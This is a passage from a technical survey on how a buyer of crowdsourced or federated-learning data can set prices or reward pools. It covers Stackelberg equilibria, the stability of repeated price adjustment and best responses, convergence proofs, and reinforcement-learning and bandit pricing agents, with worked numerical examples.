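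The paper calls this a common assumption and gives the uniform, exponential and Gaussian distributions as examples. The first two fit, but the Gaussian density rises up to its mean, so it fits only above the mean. The assumption also rules out a fairly ordinary kind of phone user, an owner who nearly always needs about ten units.

Suppose one owner has 20 units, a running cost of 0.2 and an own-use value of 0.8, and its demand follows a bell curve with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. The buyer has the same double logarithm that Zhan and colleagues use, with a scale of 66. The buyer's payoff is about 76.2 both when it buys nine units at 0.33 and when it buys nearly all twenty at 0.80. At 0.79, it gets twelve units and its payoff is about 74.5.

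The proof also has a gap. Zhan and colleagues' argument that the payoff is concave requires that no price exceed the value of the owner's last unit, but they prove this only at the best prices. At higher prices the payoff may be convex. The conclusion still holds, because the buyer can be treated as choosing quantities, with each price set to bring in the chosen quantity. Under the same assumption about demand, payments then rise ever faster with the quantity while the value of the data is concave, so the payoff has a single peak.

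Exact solutions are harder to get in more complicated games. *FEDBUD* (2026) keeps the two-stage form for federated learning, with a server that chooses payments to minimize their cost plus an estimate of lost accuracy. In *CoSIFL* (2025), the server must also decide who takes part and how many rounds to train for, and each choice affects the others. Finding the exact optimum would take too much computation, so the method first selects participants by a simple criterion, then computes the rounds and the reward for that group. In *Dynamic Data Pricing*, Bo, Yang and Wang (2025) add a broker and let prices and data quality change over time. They prove only an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody could gain more than a small amount by changing their own strategy.

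### Choosing a pool instead of a price

In the shared reward pool of Yang and colleagues, the buyer chooses the total reward, R. Each owner's hours are proportional to R, so owner i supplies XᵢR hours, where Xᵢ depends only on the owners' hourly costs. The buyer's payoff is

λ ln(1 + Σ ln(1 + XᵢR)) − R,

where λ is the scale of the value in money. This is strictly concave in R. It starts at zero and eventually falls without limit, so there is exactly one best pool, and a computer can find it by repeatedly halving the range in which it must lie.

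In the earlier group, the owners' costs are $1.00, $1.50, $2.00 and $3.00 an hour, and the first three owners take part. If λ is $249, the buyer's best pool is $81, which buys 36 hours and gives a payoff of about $443. Half that pool would give a payoff of $423, and twice that pool would give $415.

The markdown rule does not apply to a pool. Under a posted price, the buyer stops early because getting more data would mean paying everyone a higher price. With a pool, the hourly rate stays at $2.25 however much the buyer spends, so the buyer should keep adding money until the last dollar brings in a dollar's worth of data.

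Yang and colleagues calculated the hours and the reward for 1,000 users in less than half a millisecond. The difficulty is that the buyer has to know every user's hourly cost.

### One price for everyone, or a price for each worker

If the buyer can set a separate price for each worker, the rule p = V′(Q) · ε/(1 + ε) applies with each worker's own elasticity, so workers with different elasticities should get different prices. A difference in costs doesn't justify different prices if the elasticities are equal. For example, if some of the ten workers had a cost of 10q² instead of 5q², all ten would still have an elasticity of 1, and the buyer would offer them all the same price.

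Suppose instead that five of the ten workers have an extra cost of 2 per unit, perhaps because they have better-paid work elsewhere. They supply nothing below a price of 2, and above it their supply responds more strongly to price, in percentage terms, than that of the others. The best single price is 3.72, with a payoff of 21.41. With separate prices, the buyer offers 3.22 to the workers without the extra cost and 4.22 to those with it. It gets the same 2.72 units, and its payoff rises about 1 percent, to 21.66. The workers lose 0.38 in total, more than the buyer gains.

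The buyer gains much more from separate prices when a single price would leave some workers out. In the example with hobbyists and professionals, the buyer earns at most 36 with a single price. If it pays hobbyists 1 and professionals 6, it gets all nine units and earns 56.

A buyer could go further and make each worker a take-it-or-leave-it offer for a fixed quantity. In the ten-worker example, it would ask each worker for 0.44 units and pay just enough to cover that worker's costs. This would raise the buyer's payoff from 24.27 to 30.79. Of that increase, 4.50 is money workers would have kept under the single price, and 2.02 comes from the extra data. Kline similarly splits a firm's gain from fully individual wages into lower pay for people it would have hired anyway and profit on extra hires.

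Network effects, where people gain more from taking part when their friends do too, are another reason for separate prices. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2018), in *A Stackelberg Game Approach Towards Socially-Aware Incentive Mechanisms for Mobile Crowdsensing*, derive exact formulas for individual and uniform rewards. In their simulations, the buyer earned more with individual rewards while paying out about the same total. It paid more to people who influenced many others and less to those who were easily influenced. The advantage shrank as users became more alike, and it would vanish if they were identical.

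To set individual prices, the buyer needs information about each worker. Workers have no reason to report their costs truthfully, since reporting a higher cost may get them a higher price. In the version of the game by Nie and colleagues where the buyer knows only how connections are distributed across the population, the buyer offers everyone the same reward.

Separate prices also strike many people as unfair. In the example with the extra cost, the workers who are easiest to recruit get less for the same data. In the simulations of Zhan and colleagues, phone owners who get little out of their own phones receive the lowest prices. Nie and colleagues count fairness and simplicity as the main advantages of a uniform reward. Kline points out that unequal pay for similar work can damage morale and productivity. U.S. law forbids some forms of unequal pay, such as paying women less than men for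 equal work, but that law protects employees, and most crowd workers are contractors.

Whether separate prices help workers depends on the single price the buyer would otherwise have chosen. If that price was 1, the professionals would have had no work, and separate prices let them in without taking anything from the hobbyists. But if the buyer would have paid everyone 6, the hobbyists lose most of their income. Buyers are also likely to use what they learn about workers to pay less to those who would accept less.

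Researchers have proposed compromises for prices charged to customers. *Individual Fairness in Feature-Based Pricing for Monopoly Markets* (2022) requires that similar people face similar prices. *Fairness-aware Online Price Discrimination with Nonparametric Demand Models* (2021) limits the gap between the prices for different groups. The second paper mentions that Amazon once charged members of a DVD discussion site over 40 percent more than other customers. A data buyer could adopt either rule. In the ten-worker example with the extra cost, giving up separate prices would cost the buyer only 1 percent.

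A buyer on Mechanical Turk can technically offer workers separate prices, because a little-known function shows a task only to selected workers. Three of the five experiments that Dube and colleagues reanalysed relied on this function. But workers discuss buyers in online forums, so a buyer who offered different rates for the same task might not be able to keep that secret.

### What the buyer has to know

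Suppose each of the ten workers has a cost of 10q², but the buyer thinks it is 5q². They then supply half as much as the buyer expects at every price. The buyer offers 3 and gets a payoff of 17.49, about 5 percent less than the 18.37 it would get at the best price, 4. It will notice that only 1.5 units came in instead of the expected 3. Learning methods use this kind of evidence to find the best price without asking workers about their costs.

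A buyer who sets one price for everyone needs to know the least, because it can work with total supply and ignore who supplies what. The other schemes require private facts about each person:

| What the buyer chooses | What it must know about workers |
|---|---|
| One price for everyone | How much they supply in total at each price |
| A separate price for each phone owner (Zhan and colleagues) | Each owner's spare capacity, running cost, value of own use, and distribution of own demand |
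| A shared reward pool (Yang and colleagues) | Each owner's hourly cost |
| A separate reward for each user, with network effects (Nie and colleagues) | How much each user enjoys taking part, the cost per unit of effort, and how strongly each user influences each of the others |
| A take-it-or-leave-it offer to each worker | Each worker's full cost at every quantity |

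## Repeated price adjustment: when it settles and when it swings

A buyer who doesn't know the workers' costs can still post a price, count the units that come in, and change the price for the next round. Even with very simple adjustment rules, the price may never settle, or it may settle at the wrong level.

### Paying what the last unit was worth

Suppose the buyer in the ten-worker example pays next round what the last unit was worth to it this round. The workers supply p units at a price of p, and the last of them is worth 24/(1 + p), so the rule changes the price from p to

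24/(1 + p).

A buyer who starts at 3, the best price, finds that the last unit was worth 6 and offers 6. Workers then supply six units, the last worth only 3.43, so the price drops to 3.43. It then goes to 5.42, 3.74, 5.06 and 3.96, approaching the rest point of 4.42, the price that the rule leaves unchanged.

The slope of the rule at the rest point determines whether the swings shrink. A small error in the price is multiplied by roughly the slope each round. Here the slope is −24/(1 + 4.42)², or −0.82. Because it is negative, the price lands on the other side of the rest point each time. The error still shrinks by about 18 percent a round because the slope's size is below 1, so it takes about 11 rounds to cut an error to a tenth of its size.

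The price settles at 4.42 instead of the best price, 3, because the rule ignores the cost of paying more for all the other units. The buyer could not detect this from the prices, which would look the same if the rule had found the best price.

### When the price swings

Now suppose the workers supply p² units in total, as could happen if a higher price both attracts more people and leads each of them to work longer. The elasticity of supply is then 2, and the rule takes the price from p to 24/(1 + p²). The rest point is 2.77 and the slope there is −1.77, so each error is larger than the one before. The table starts from 2.70, close to the rest point, and also shows a more cautious buyer who moves only half the way each round.

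| Round | Price, full steps | Units bought, full steps | Price, half steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.70 | 7.3 | 2.700 |
| 1 | 2.90 | 8.4 | 2.798 |
| 2 | 2.56 | 6.5 | 2.758 |
| 3 | 3.18 | 10.1 | 2.773 |
| 4 | 2.16 | 4.7 | 2.767 |
| 5 | 4.24 | 18.0 | 2.770 |
| 6 | 1.26 | 1.6 | 2.769 |

With full steps, the price goes on to 9.24, 0.28 and 22.3, and eventually alternates between about 0.04 and 24. The buyer gets almost no data at the low price, and at the high price it pays about 13,750 for 574 units worth about 150 to it. Capping the price at 5 would prevent losses this large, but the price would still alternate between 5 and 0.92.

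Economists call this pattern a cobweb, a name Nicholas Kaldor gave it in 1934. In the classic version, farmers decide how much to plant based on last year's price. A high price leads to a large crop, which brings the price down, and the low price leads to a small crop. The swings grow if supply is more elastic than demand at the rest point, and shrink if it is less elastic.

When the value of the data is a ln(1 + bQ), the slope at the rest point is −ε · bQ/(1 + bQ), where ε is the elasticity of supply. The fraction is always below 1, so the price settles whenever ε is 1 or less. With the elasticity of 0.1 that Dube and colleagues estimated for Mechanical Turk, a parcel company that started at five cents a label would go to 18.2 cents, then 16.2, then 16.3, and stay there. Its payoff at 16.3 cents would be 29 percent lower than at its best price, which is about 1.8 cents.

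When workers' supply responds weakly to price, the rule settles quickly but at far too high a price, because the best price is only a small fraction of what the last unit is worth. When supply responds strongly, the rule would settle close to the best price (2.77 against 2.39 when supply is p²), but it may never settle.

Critics of the cobweb model doubted that people are so short-sighted. Ronald Coase and R. H. Fowler argued in 1935 that pig farmers consider several years of prices, which evens out the swings. In 1989 C. P. Wellford ran twelve laboratory sessions, each with five people and thirty periods. Even where the theory predicted growing swings, the participants moved towards the equilibrium, though prices varied more than in the stable version. A buyer who saw the price drop from 4.24 to 1.26 would probably also reconsider, but a program that sets prices would continue unless somebody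 had added a check.

### Smaller steps and a better target

Let s be the share of the way that the buyer moves towards the new price. A small error is then multiplied each round by

1 − s(1 + 1.77) = 1 − 2.77s.

Each round multiplies the price error by about 1 − 2.77s, where s is the step size. (It is a coincidence that the rest point is also 2.77.) The error shrinks if this multiplier lies between −1 and 1, which requires s to be below 2/2.77, or 0.72. With half steps the multiplier is −0.38, and the table shows the price settling within a few rounds. At s = 0.8 it is −1.22 and the price swings again. Very small steps are safe but slow, and at s = 0.05 it takes about 16 rounds to cut an error to a tenth. The limit on s depends on how strongly the workers respond to price, so a buyer who doesn't know the workers' costs doesn't know the limit either.

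Smaller steps don't change the price at which the adjustment settles. The cautious buyer still ends up at 2.77 instead of the optimal 2.39, and its payoff is 4.5 percent below the maximum. To reach the maximum, the buyer has to aim for the price given by the markdown rule, which is half of the last unit's value when supply is p and two-thirds of it when supply is p².

| Supply | Price for the next round | Rest point | Slope | With full steps |
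|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | Value of the last unit | 4.42 | −0.82 | Settles, too high |
| p | Half of that value | 3.00 | −0.75 | Settles at the best price |
| p² | Value of the last unit | 2.77 | −1.77 | Swings |
| p² | Two-thirds of that value | 2.39 | −1.70 | Swings around the best price |

In the last row, the buyer has the right target but reaches it only by moving less than 74 percent of the way there each round. The corrected rule also needs the elasticity, which the buyer can learn only by trying different prices.

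### Workers who share a pool

Workers who share a reward pool have to guess one another's hours, and their guesses can swing even if the buyer never changes the pool. The model of Yang and colleagues has a single equilibrium, but workers who adjust step by step may not reach it.

Suppose n identical workers share a pool of R and each hour costs them c. If the others together supply S hours, a worker's best response is

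√(RS/c) − S,

or nothing if this is negative. With five workers, a pool of $100 and a cost of $1 an hour, the equilibrium is 16 hours each. Suppose everybody starts at 17 hours and then, each round, gives the best response to what the others did in the round before.

| Round | Hours per worker | Total hours | What the pool pays per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.0 | 85.0 | $1.18 |
| 1 | 14.5 | 72.3 | $1.38 |
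| 2 | 18.2 | 91.0 | $1.10 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 62.5 | $1.60 |
| 4 | 20.7 | 103.5 | $0.97 |
| 5 | 8.2 | 40.9 | $2.44 |
| 6 | 24.5 | 122.4 | $0.82 |
| 7 | 1.0 | 5.2 | $19.21 |
| 8 | 16.2 | 81.2 | $1.23 |

In round 6 every worker loses money, and in round 7 the buyer pays $100 for about five hours of sensing. Round 8 comes out near 16 by chance, but the swings then start to grow again.

Each worker's reaction is quite mild. If the others together supply one hour more than at the equilibrium, a worker cuts back by (n − 2)/(2(n − 1)) hours, which is 0.375 for five workers. But each worker has n − 1 others, and when all of them are one hour too high, the worker cuts back n − 1 times as much. A shared error is therefore multiplied each round by

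−(n − 2)/2.

With three workers the error halves each round, with four it stays the same size to a first approximation, and with five or more it grows. Each round multiplies the error by −1.5 for five workers and by −49 for a hundred. If the workers moved only part of the way each round, that part would have to be below 4/n for the error to shrink, where n is the number of workers. For a hundred workers, the limit is 4 percent.

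Economists first met this problem in competition between firms. When customers spend a fixed total of R on a product whatever its price, each firm's revenue is R times its share of total output, the same formula as in the shared pool. Puu (2008), in *On the stability of Cournot equilibrium when the number of competitors increases*, gives the multiplier −(n − 2)/2 for such firms and traces the puzzle back to Palander, who found a similar limit for markets with linear demand in 1939. Lampart (2012), in *Stability of the Cournot equilibrium for a Cournot oligopoly model*, proved that with identical costs the equilibrium attracts nearby starting points when there are two or three firms. With more than four, it is a saddle, where some errors shrink and others grow. For example, with five workers, the error dies out if one works an hour too much and another an hour too little, but grows if all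 five work too much.

Puu attributes the instability to the assumption that every unit costs the same, which means that any firm could grow without limit. When he gives firms a capacity that shrinks as their number rises, the instability goes away. Phone owners also have limited capacity, since batteries run out. Rising hourly costs also remove the instability. If working t hours costs each worker (k/2)t², the multiplier becomes −(n − 2)/(n + 2), which is always smaller than 1 in size. Five workers would then cut a shared error by more than half each round, but a hundred would cut it by only 4 percent. The instability therefore depends on assuming constant hourly costs and unlimited hours.

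### Taking turns

The swings also depend on all the workers adjusting at once. After a round in which everyone works 17 hours, all five see that there is too much work for the pool and cut back, although a cut by one or two of them would have been enough. If they take turns, each worker sees the others' earlier corrections before adjusting. Starting from 17 hours, all five are then within a third of an hour of 16 by the time each has moved twice.

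Ghosh and Goldberg (2023), in *Best-Response Dynamics in Lottery Contests*, prove that this works for any number of identical players. In a lottery contest, which Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980, rivals spend effort to win a prize, and each one's chance of winning is proportional to their effort. Bitcoin mining is an example, and the average payoffs are the same as in the shared pool. At each step, one player picked at random gives a best response. When every player is equally likely to be picked, the number of steps needed grows only a little faster than the number of players.

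Their proof uses a function of all players' choices that never increases when one player gives a best response, so the group moves steadily towards the function's lowest point. When several players move at once, they can overshoot that point. *Best-Response Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs* (Ghosh, 2023) extends the result to identical players whose costs rise faster than their effort, though the guaranteed convergence is slower.

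Taking turns may not help when costs differ. Ghosh and Goldberg found examples in which even two players never settle. In the shared pool, two workers who take turns multiply a small error by −(c₁ − c₂)²/(4c₁c₂) each time both have moved, so the error shrinks only if the higher hourly cost is less than about 5.8 times the lower one. Gaps that large are plausible in a crowd that includes both students and professionals.

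*Continuous-Time Best-Response and Related Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs* (2024) proves that unequal workers always reach the equilibrium, and quickly, if they all move continuously towards their best responses. This is the limiting case of very small steps. Real workers decide at intervals, so how closely they match this case depends on how gradually they change their hours. A buyer who knew everybody's costs could avoid the swings by publishing the equilibrium hours, since no worker would gain by choosing different hours if the others followed the advice.

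### Counting on the workers' reaction

A buyer can also adjust its price by following the gradient, which means moving the price in whichever direction raises its payoff. But the direction depends on whether the buyer expects the workers to react. The buyer's payoff is V(Q) − pQ. When the price rises slightly, the buyer pays more for the Q units it already gets, and it also gets Q′(p) extra units, each worth V′(Q) and costing p. The total derivative includes both effects:

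−Q + (V′(Q) − p) · Q′(p).

The naive gradient, or partial derivative, treats the supply as fixed, so only the term −Q remains. This is negative whenever the buyer gets any data, so a buyer who follows it always cuts the price. In the ten-worker example, a buyer who starts at a price of 3 and moves by a tenth of the naive gradient cuts the price by 10 percent each round. After 20 rounds the price is 0.36 and the buyer's payoff has fallen from 24.27 to about 7.3. The price converges smoothly to zero, where the buyer gets no data.

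Paying what the last unit was worth is the opposite mistake. That rule settles where V′(Q) = p because it leaves out −Q, the loss from paying more for units the buyer already gets. Only the full expression is zero at the best price of 3, where a loss of 3 on those units cancels a gain of 3 on the extra one.

The buyer's total derivative in this example is 24/(1 + p) − 2p, which is zero at p = 3. If the buyer changes the price by η times this derivative each round, a small gap between the price and 3 is multiplied by 1 − 3.5η. Even with the correct derivative, then, the price settles at 3 only if η is below 0.57. If the workers respond to the previous round's price instead of the current one, η must be below 0.40.

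Some convergence proofs assume that the naive (partial) gradient does not differ too much in direction from the full gradient. *Learning in Stackelberg Mean Field Games* (2025), which studies a leader facing a very large crowd of followers, requires the two gradients to make an acute angle, so that a step along one also makes progress along the other. This assumption lets the leader depend on the crowd's behaviour, which earlier proofs largely ruled out. But it doesn't hold in the ten-worker example, where at any price below 3 the full gradient points toward a higher price and the partial gradient toward a lower one.

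### What the convergence proofs require

To use the total derivative, the buyer needs Q′(p), the workers' reaction to a price change. Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, derive it from the optimality condition of the followers, who here are the workers. A worker in the example stops adding data when p − 10q is zero. If p rises by 1, q has to rise by a tenth to keep this at zero, so ten workers together supply one more unit. The buyer therefore needs to know how quickly the workers' marginal costs rise, but doesn't need to solve for their whole supply curve.

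Fiez and colleagues prove that a leader who follows the total derivative converges to a local Stackelberg equilibrium with probability 1 if the followers give their exact best response each time. "Local" means that no small change of price would help the leader. The leader can use noisy gradient estimates as long as they are right on average. Its steps must shrink over time, slowly enough that the leader can still move any distance but fast enough that the noise averages out. Steps proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet both requirements.

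If the followers are also adjusting gradually, the leader has to learn more slowly than they do, with the ratio of its step size to theirs falling towards zero. The followers then look to the leader as if they have already settled. For a data buyer, this means leaving each price in place long enough for workers to notice it and respond.

The guarantee is strongest in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, because the method's only stable resting points there are Stackelberg equilibria. Buying data is not zero-sum, since both sides gain from the trade. Fiez and colleagues warn that in games that are not zero-sum, the updates may circle forever or settle at a point that is not a Stackelberg equilibrium. *Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Value Iteration for General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (2026) describes similar cycles for a reinforcement learning method.

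*Implicit Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff, 2020) shows that, with fixed step sizes, the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per round if the players start close enough to a Stackelberg equilibrium and the matrix describing how small errors spread between them meets a certain condition. The underlying test extends the slope test above to many variables and requires every multiplier of a small error to be smaller than 1 in size. With noisy gradients and shrinking steps, players who start close enough converge with probability 1.

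They also tested the method on generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces samples and another is trained to tell them from real ones. In one test, networks that both followed their partial gradients cycled until the shrinking steps damped the cycles, while the version with a leader converged quickly. This is encouraging, although the two networks' objectives are almost directly opposed, unlike those of a buyer and its workers.

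If workers respond fully to a posted price each round and the buyer's payoff has a single peak, the total derivative is zero only at the best price, so wrong resting points are less of a concern. If the payoff has several peaks, as with the phone owner who almost always needs ten units, the buyer may stop at a lower peak because the guarantee is only local.

A shared pool is harder because each worker's reaction depends on everyone else's, so computing the total derivative requires inverting a matrix with a row for every worker. Niu, Wang and Ziani (2025) avoid this in *Finding a Multiple Follower Stackelberg Equilibrium* by adding a penalty to the leader's objective for any gap between the followers' choices and their best responses. They prove convergence if the followers' game is smooth and strongly monotone, which guarantees a single, stable equilibrium among the followers.

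The five workers in the pool meet the monotonicity condition near their equilibrium, even though their simultaneous best responses diverge. In Niu and colleagues' method, the followers take small gradient steps, which avoids overshooting. The guaranteed running time is long, since halving the permitted error multiplies it by more than 64. The method also requires the followers' payoff functions, so it is better suited to a buyer simulating a market than to one learning about real workers.

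All these proofs assume that the followers' best response depends only on the leader's current choice. But the transcription workers in the experiment by Doerrenberg and colleagues also remembered earlier prices. If a buyer's workers do the same, the supply at a given price changes while the buyer is searching, and the best price may change too.

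## Reinforcement-learning agents that learn what to pay

A reinforcement-learning agent can set prices without knowing how strongly workers react to a price change, which a buyer who follows the total derivative has to know. The agent posts a price, records the payoff, and shifts its policy towards the prices that gave the highest payoffs.

### The buyer's problem as a decision process

Zhan and colleagues treat their phone-sensing game as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action. The state contains each phone owner's price and quantity for the last few rounds, so with five owners and five rounds it has 50 numbers. The agent sets a separate price for each owner, and its reward is the buyer's payoff multiplied by a constant that keeps it in a convenient range.

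Suppose the buyer in the ten-worker example remembers two rounds and has just tried prices of 2 and 4. The state is then the (price, units) pairs (2, 2) and (4, 4). If the agent now posts a price of 3, it gets 3 units and a reward of 24.27, and the state becomes (4, 4) and (3, 3). None of these steps uses the workers' costs, but the agent needs the value of the data to compute its reward. A parcel company would therefore have to decide what extra labels are worth before it could train an agent to buy them.

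At a discount factor of 0.99 per round, a payoff 100 rounds away counts 37 percent as much as one today. The discount factor affects the buyer's choice of price only if today's price changes later payoffs. Today's price would change them if the workers resembled those in the transcription experiment of Doerrenberg and colleagues, who were quick to quit after a pay cut. A cut might then raise the buyer's payoff in the current round but lower it over the next twenty.

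### A pricing agent trained with PPO

Zhan and colleagues train their agent with PPO (proximal policy optimization), an algorithm that limits how far the policy moves in one update. It uses two neural networks. The actor takes the state and produces a probability distribution over prices, from which the agent draws the next price. The critic takes the state and estimates the total reward still to come. A price's advantage is the difference between what it earned and the critic's estimate.

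Suppose that in the ten-worker example the actor draws prices from a bell curve with a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and the critic's estimate of the payoff is 23.82 per round. Counting only the current round, a price of 2.7 earns 24.11, an advantage of 0.29, and a price of 2.3 earns 23.36, an advantage of −0.45. The update makes 2.7 more likely and 2.3 less likely, which it can do by raising the mean.

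PPO then limits how far the mean can move. Let f be the probability of a price under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and A the price's advantage. The actor maximizes the average of

min(f · A, clip(f) · A),

where clip(f) is f held between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, a common setting, the price of 2.7 stops pulling on the policy once it has become 20 percent more likely. This happens when the mean reaches about 2.54. The price of 2.3 stops pushing at almost the same point, when it has become 20 percent less likely. The agent then has to collect new prices before it can go further, so one lucky batch can't throw the price a long way off.

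One pass of the loop goes like this:

1. The actor takes the current state and draws a price for each phone owner.
2. The owners choose their quantities, and the buyer pays them and computes its payoff.
3. The agent stores the old state, the prices, the reward and the new state.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, the agent updates both networks several times on the stored records. The actor follows the clipped rule, and the critic reduces the squared error between its estimates and the rewards that followed.
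5. The agent deletes the records and starts the next batch from the last state.

The two update formulas printed in the paper have their signs reversed. Implemented as printed, they would move the actor towards worse prices and make the critic less accurate. The paper's estimate of the advantage is also noisy, because it adds up all the rewards from a given round to the end of the batch. In a batch of 20, the first price gets credit or blame for the rewards of 19 later rounds.

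In the simulation, five phone owners each have 20 units to sell. Each owner's own demand is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 25 units, and their running costs and own-use values are random numbers between 0 and 1. The buyer's value parameter λ is 50. The learned prices and quantities quickly approach the equilibrium that Zhan and colleagues compute from the owners' private information.

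This is an easy test, however. The simulated owners respond immediately, follow the supply formula exactly and have no memory, so the best prices are the same whatever happened before. The agent doesn't need the history that makes up its state, and the task is close to a one-step choice repeated many times. Uniform demand also makes each owner's supply a straight line between its two end points. A buyer who knew this could calculate the equilibrium after two rounds by trying two prices on the rising part of each line, for all five owners at once. The agent still reached the equilibrium without knowing the shape of the supply curve.

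Simulated trials are also free, whereas a data buyer pays for every real one. In Rawat's simulations, exact methods generally match or beat learning where they are feasible, and Rawat argues that the successes of reinforcement learning depend on an accurate simulator.

### Choosing from a list of prices

Zhan and colleagues used PPO because earlier agents could only choose from a list of prices. Q-learning, the best-known such method, keeps a table with a number Q(s, a) for each state s and action a, which estimates the total reward from taking that action and acting well afterwards. After each round with reward r and next state s′, it moves the entry part of the way towards

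r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where γ is the discount factor and the maximum is over all the actions a′ available next. If workers have no memory, one row of the table is enough and the entries amount to a running average of the payoff at each price.

The Q-learning table becomes too big when the buyer sets several prices, since five phone owners with 20 possible prices each give 3.2 million combinations for every state. A deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural network that can generalize from one state to similar ones, but it still has to compare the actions one by one. *A Secure Mobile Crowdsensing Game with Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses both the table and the network in a game where phone owners may send faked readings to save effort or protect their privacy. The server announces a payment for each level of accuracy, and the owners then decide how accurate to be.

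A buyer who sets a single price loses little by choosing it from a list. In the ten-worker example, a list with steps of half a unit always has a price within a quarter of a unit of the best one, so the buyer loses less than half a percent of its payoff. Crowd-work sites pay in whole cents anyway. Continuous prices help a buyer who sets many prices at once, because an actor can output five prices directly instead of scoring 3.2 million combinations.

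### Paying for fresh readings

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *AoI-guaranteed Incentive Mechanism for Mobile Crowdsensing with Freshness Concerns*, study a platform that needs recent data, such as traffic readings. AoI is age of information, the time since a worker collected the reading that the platform holds. Workers choose how often to upload, and the platform pays a rate per unit of upload frequency.

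All uploads pass through one queue for cleaning, so too many of them can make the data older. In a test with two workers, both kept the average age of their data within the limit only when the queue ran at 60 or 70 percent of capacity, not at 40 or 80 percent. The buyer can therefore pay a higher rate and get staler data, which cannot happen in models that assume more data is always better.

The platform's agent learns this from its reward, which is the buyer's payoff minus two penalties. One grows as total uploads exceed a limit, and the other grows as each worker's data exceed the permitted age. Xu and colleagues present the age limit as a guarantee, but that seems too strong for the learning version, because a penalty discourages breaches without preventing them, especially while the agent is still exploring.

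The agent uses TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient). Its actor outputs one rate, and the agent adds a little random noise to it to explore other rates. Two critics estimate the value of each rate, and training uses the lower estimate, because a single critic tends to overestimate some rates and the actor then drifts towards them.

TD3 also keeps up to 4,000 old rounds in this system and trains on random samples of 256, while PPO discards each batch after using it. Reusing old rounds suits a buyer who has to pay for every trial, though they can mislead the agent if the workers have changed since.

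The workers in this simulation are learning agents too. Each sees the platform's rates and the other workers' past upload frequencies, and adjusts its own frequency to raise its profit. When the platform sets one rate for all ten workers, that rate fluctuates mostly in the first 70 time slots and then settles. Two workers with identical circumstances end up uploading at almost the same frequency. The platform's reward is slightly below the optimum that Xu and colleagues calculate from known parameters.

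The agents could choose only rates between 350 and 600 and frequencies between 0.3 and 1.2, so they never tried rates that were far too low. A real buyer would have to find such a range first.

### Learning the size of a pool

*A Learning-based Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning*, by Zhan, Li and colleagues, applies PPO to a buyer who announces a total payment instead of a price. The participants are computers that gather data from nearby devices, and they split the payment by the same rule as in the shared pool of Yang and colleagues. The buyer is a server that sets each payment based on the last five payments and the participants' responses to them, and it updates its networks every 20 rounds.

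The participants also learn with PPO. Each time the server announces a payment, they play the pool game repeatedly in a simulator until their choices settle, then train the model. Real participants would have to do the same, or somebody would have to simulate them.

The main test has two participants, whose costs are 1.5 and 4 per unit of data. The pool formula says that a payment of R brings in R/5.5 units in total. If the server values X units at 10 ln(1 + X), its payoff is

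10 ln(1 + R/5.5) − R,

which is highest at R = 4.5. (The paper lists the factor of 10 twice, but its reported results fit only one of them.) The learned payment converges to this value over 200 episodes, or about 4,000 payments if an episode is 20 rounds. The participants settle at about 0.60 and 0.22 units. When the lower cost rises from 1.5 to 3.5, the best payment falls to 2.5 and the learned payment falls with it.

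Two participants are easier to handle, because simultaneous best responses become unstable in larger groups. The paper also tests up to ten participants with random costs. As the group grows from two to ten, the server's payoff rises from about 3.2 to 7.2, and the participants' average payoff falls by 94.8 percent because competition pushes the hourly rate down towards their costs. PPO may help keep larger groups stable, because its clipped updates limit how much each agent changes its strategy at a time.

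Several buyers may also be learning at once. *Free Market of Multi-Leader Multi-Follower Mobile Crowdsensing* (2020) proves that a game between several buyers and a shared group of phone owners has an equilibrium, and gives each buyer an agent that learns its own prices. The amount of data a price brings in then depends on the rivals' prices, and the rivals' policies keep changing during training, so in this setting the recent history contains information an agent can use.

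### Testing a short list of prices

If workers respond only to the current price, a buyer can drop the state and the neural networks and use a bandit algorithm. The algorithm starts with a list of prices whose average payoffs are unknown, and divides the rounds between trying different prices and using the one that looks best so far. The buyer's regret is the payoff it loses while learning, compared with using the best price on the list from the start.

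In the ten-worker example, the buyer chooses among prices of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If the workers always respond to a given price in the same way, the buyer can try each price once and then stay at 3. Its regret is then 18.45, less than one round's payoff.

Suppose the workers' moods and schedules vary, so that the payoff at any price has a standard deviation of 4 from round to round. The buyer then needs repeated trials to tell the prices apart. For the table, we assume that the buyer rejects a price when its average payoff is lower than the average at a price of 3 by twice the standard error of the difference, and that it tries both prices equally often.

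| Price | Average payoff | Loss per round compared with 3 | Rounds needed to reject it | Total loss in those rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.64 | 8.64 | 2 | 17 |
| 2 | 22.37 | 1.90 | 36 | 69 |
| 4 | 22.63 | 1.64 | 48 | 79 |
| 5 | 18.00 | 6.27 | 4 | 25 |

Learning costs the buyer about 190 in total, equivalent to eight rounds at the best price. Most of this loss comes from trying prices close to the best one. If a price loses Δ per round, the number of trials needed to reject it grows with 1/Δ², so the total loss from trying it grows with 1/Δ.

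A longer list of prices can hurt the buyer for the same reason. Adding 2.5 and 3.5 would lose the buyer about 580 more units before it could reject them with the same confidence. If the best price lay halfway between two whole numbers, the longer list would gain the buyer less than half a unit per round, so it would take over a thousand rounds to make up that loss.

UCB (upper confidence bound) is a standard way to choose which price to try next. It scores each price by its average payoff so far plus a bonus that shrinks each time the buyer tries that price, then posts the price with the highest score. A price can therefore score well because its average payoff is high or because the buyer has rarely tried it. For a fixed list of prices, the number of rounds in which the buyer posts each inferior price grows only with the logarithm of the total number of rounds, so the average regret per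 round falls towards zero.

### When the trials use up a budget

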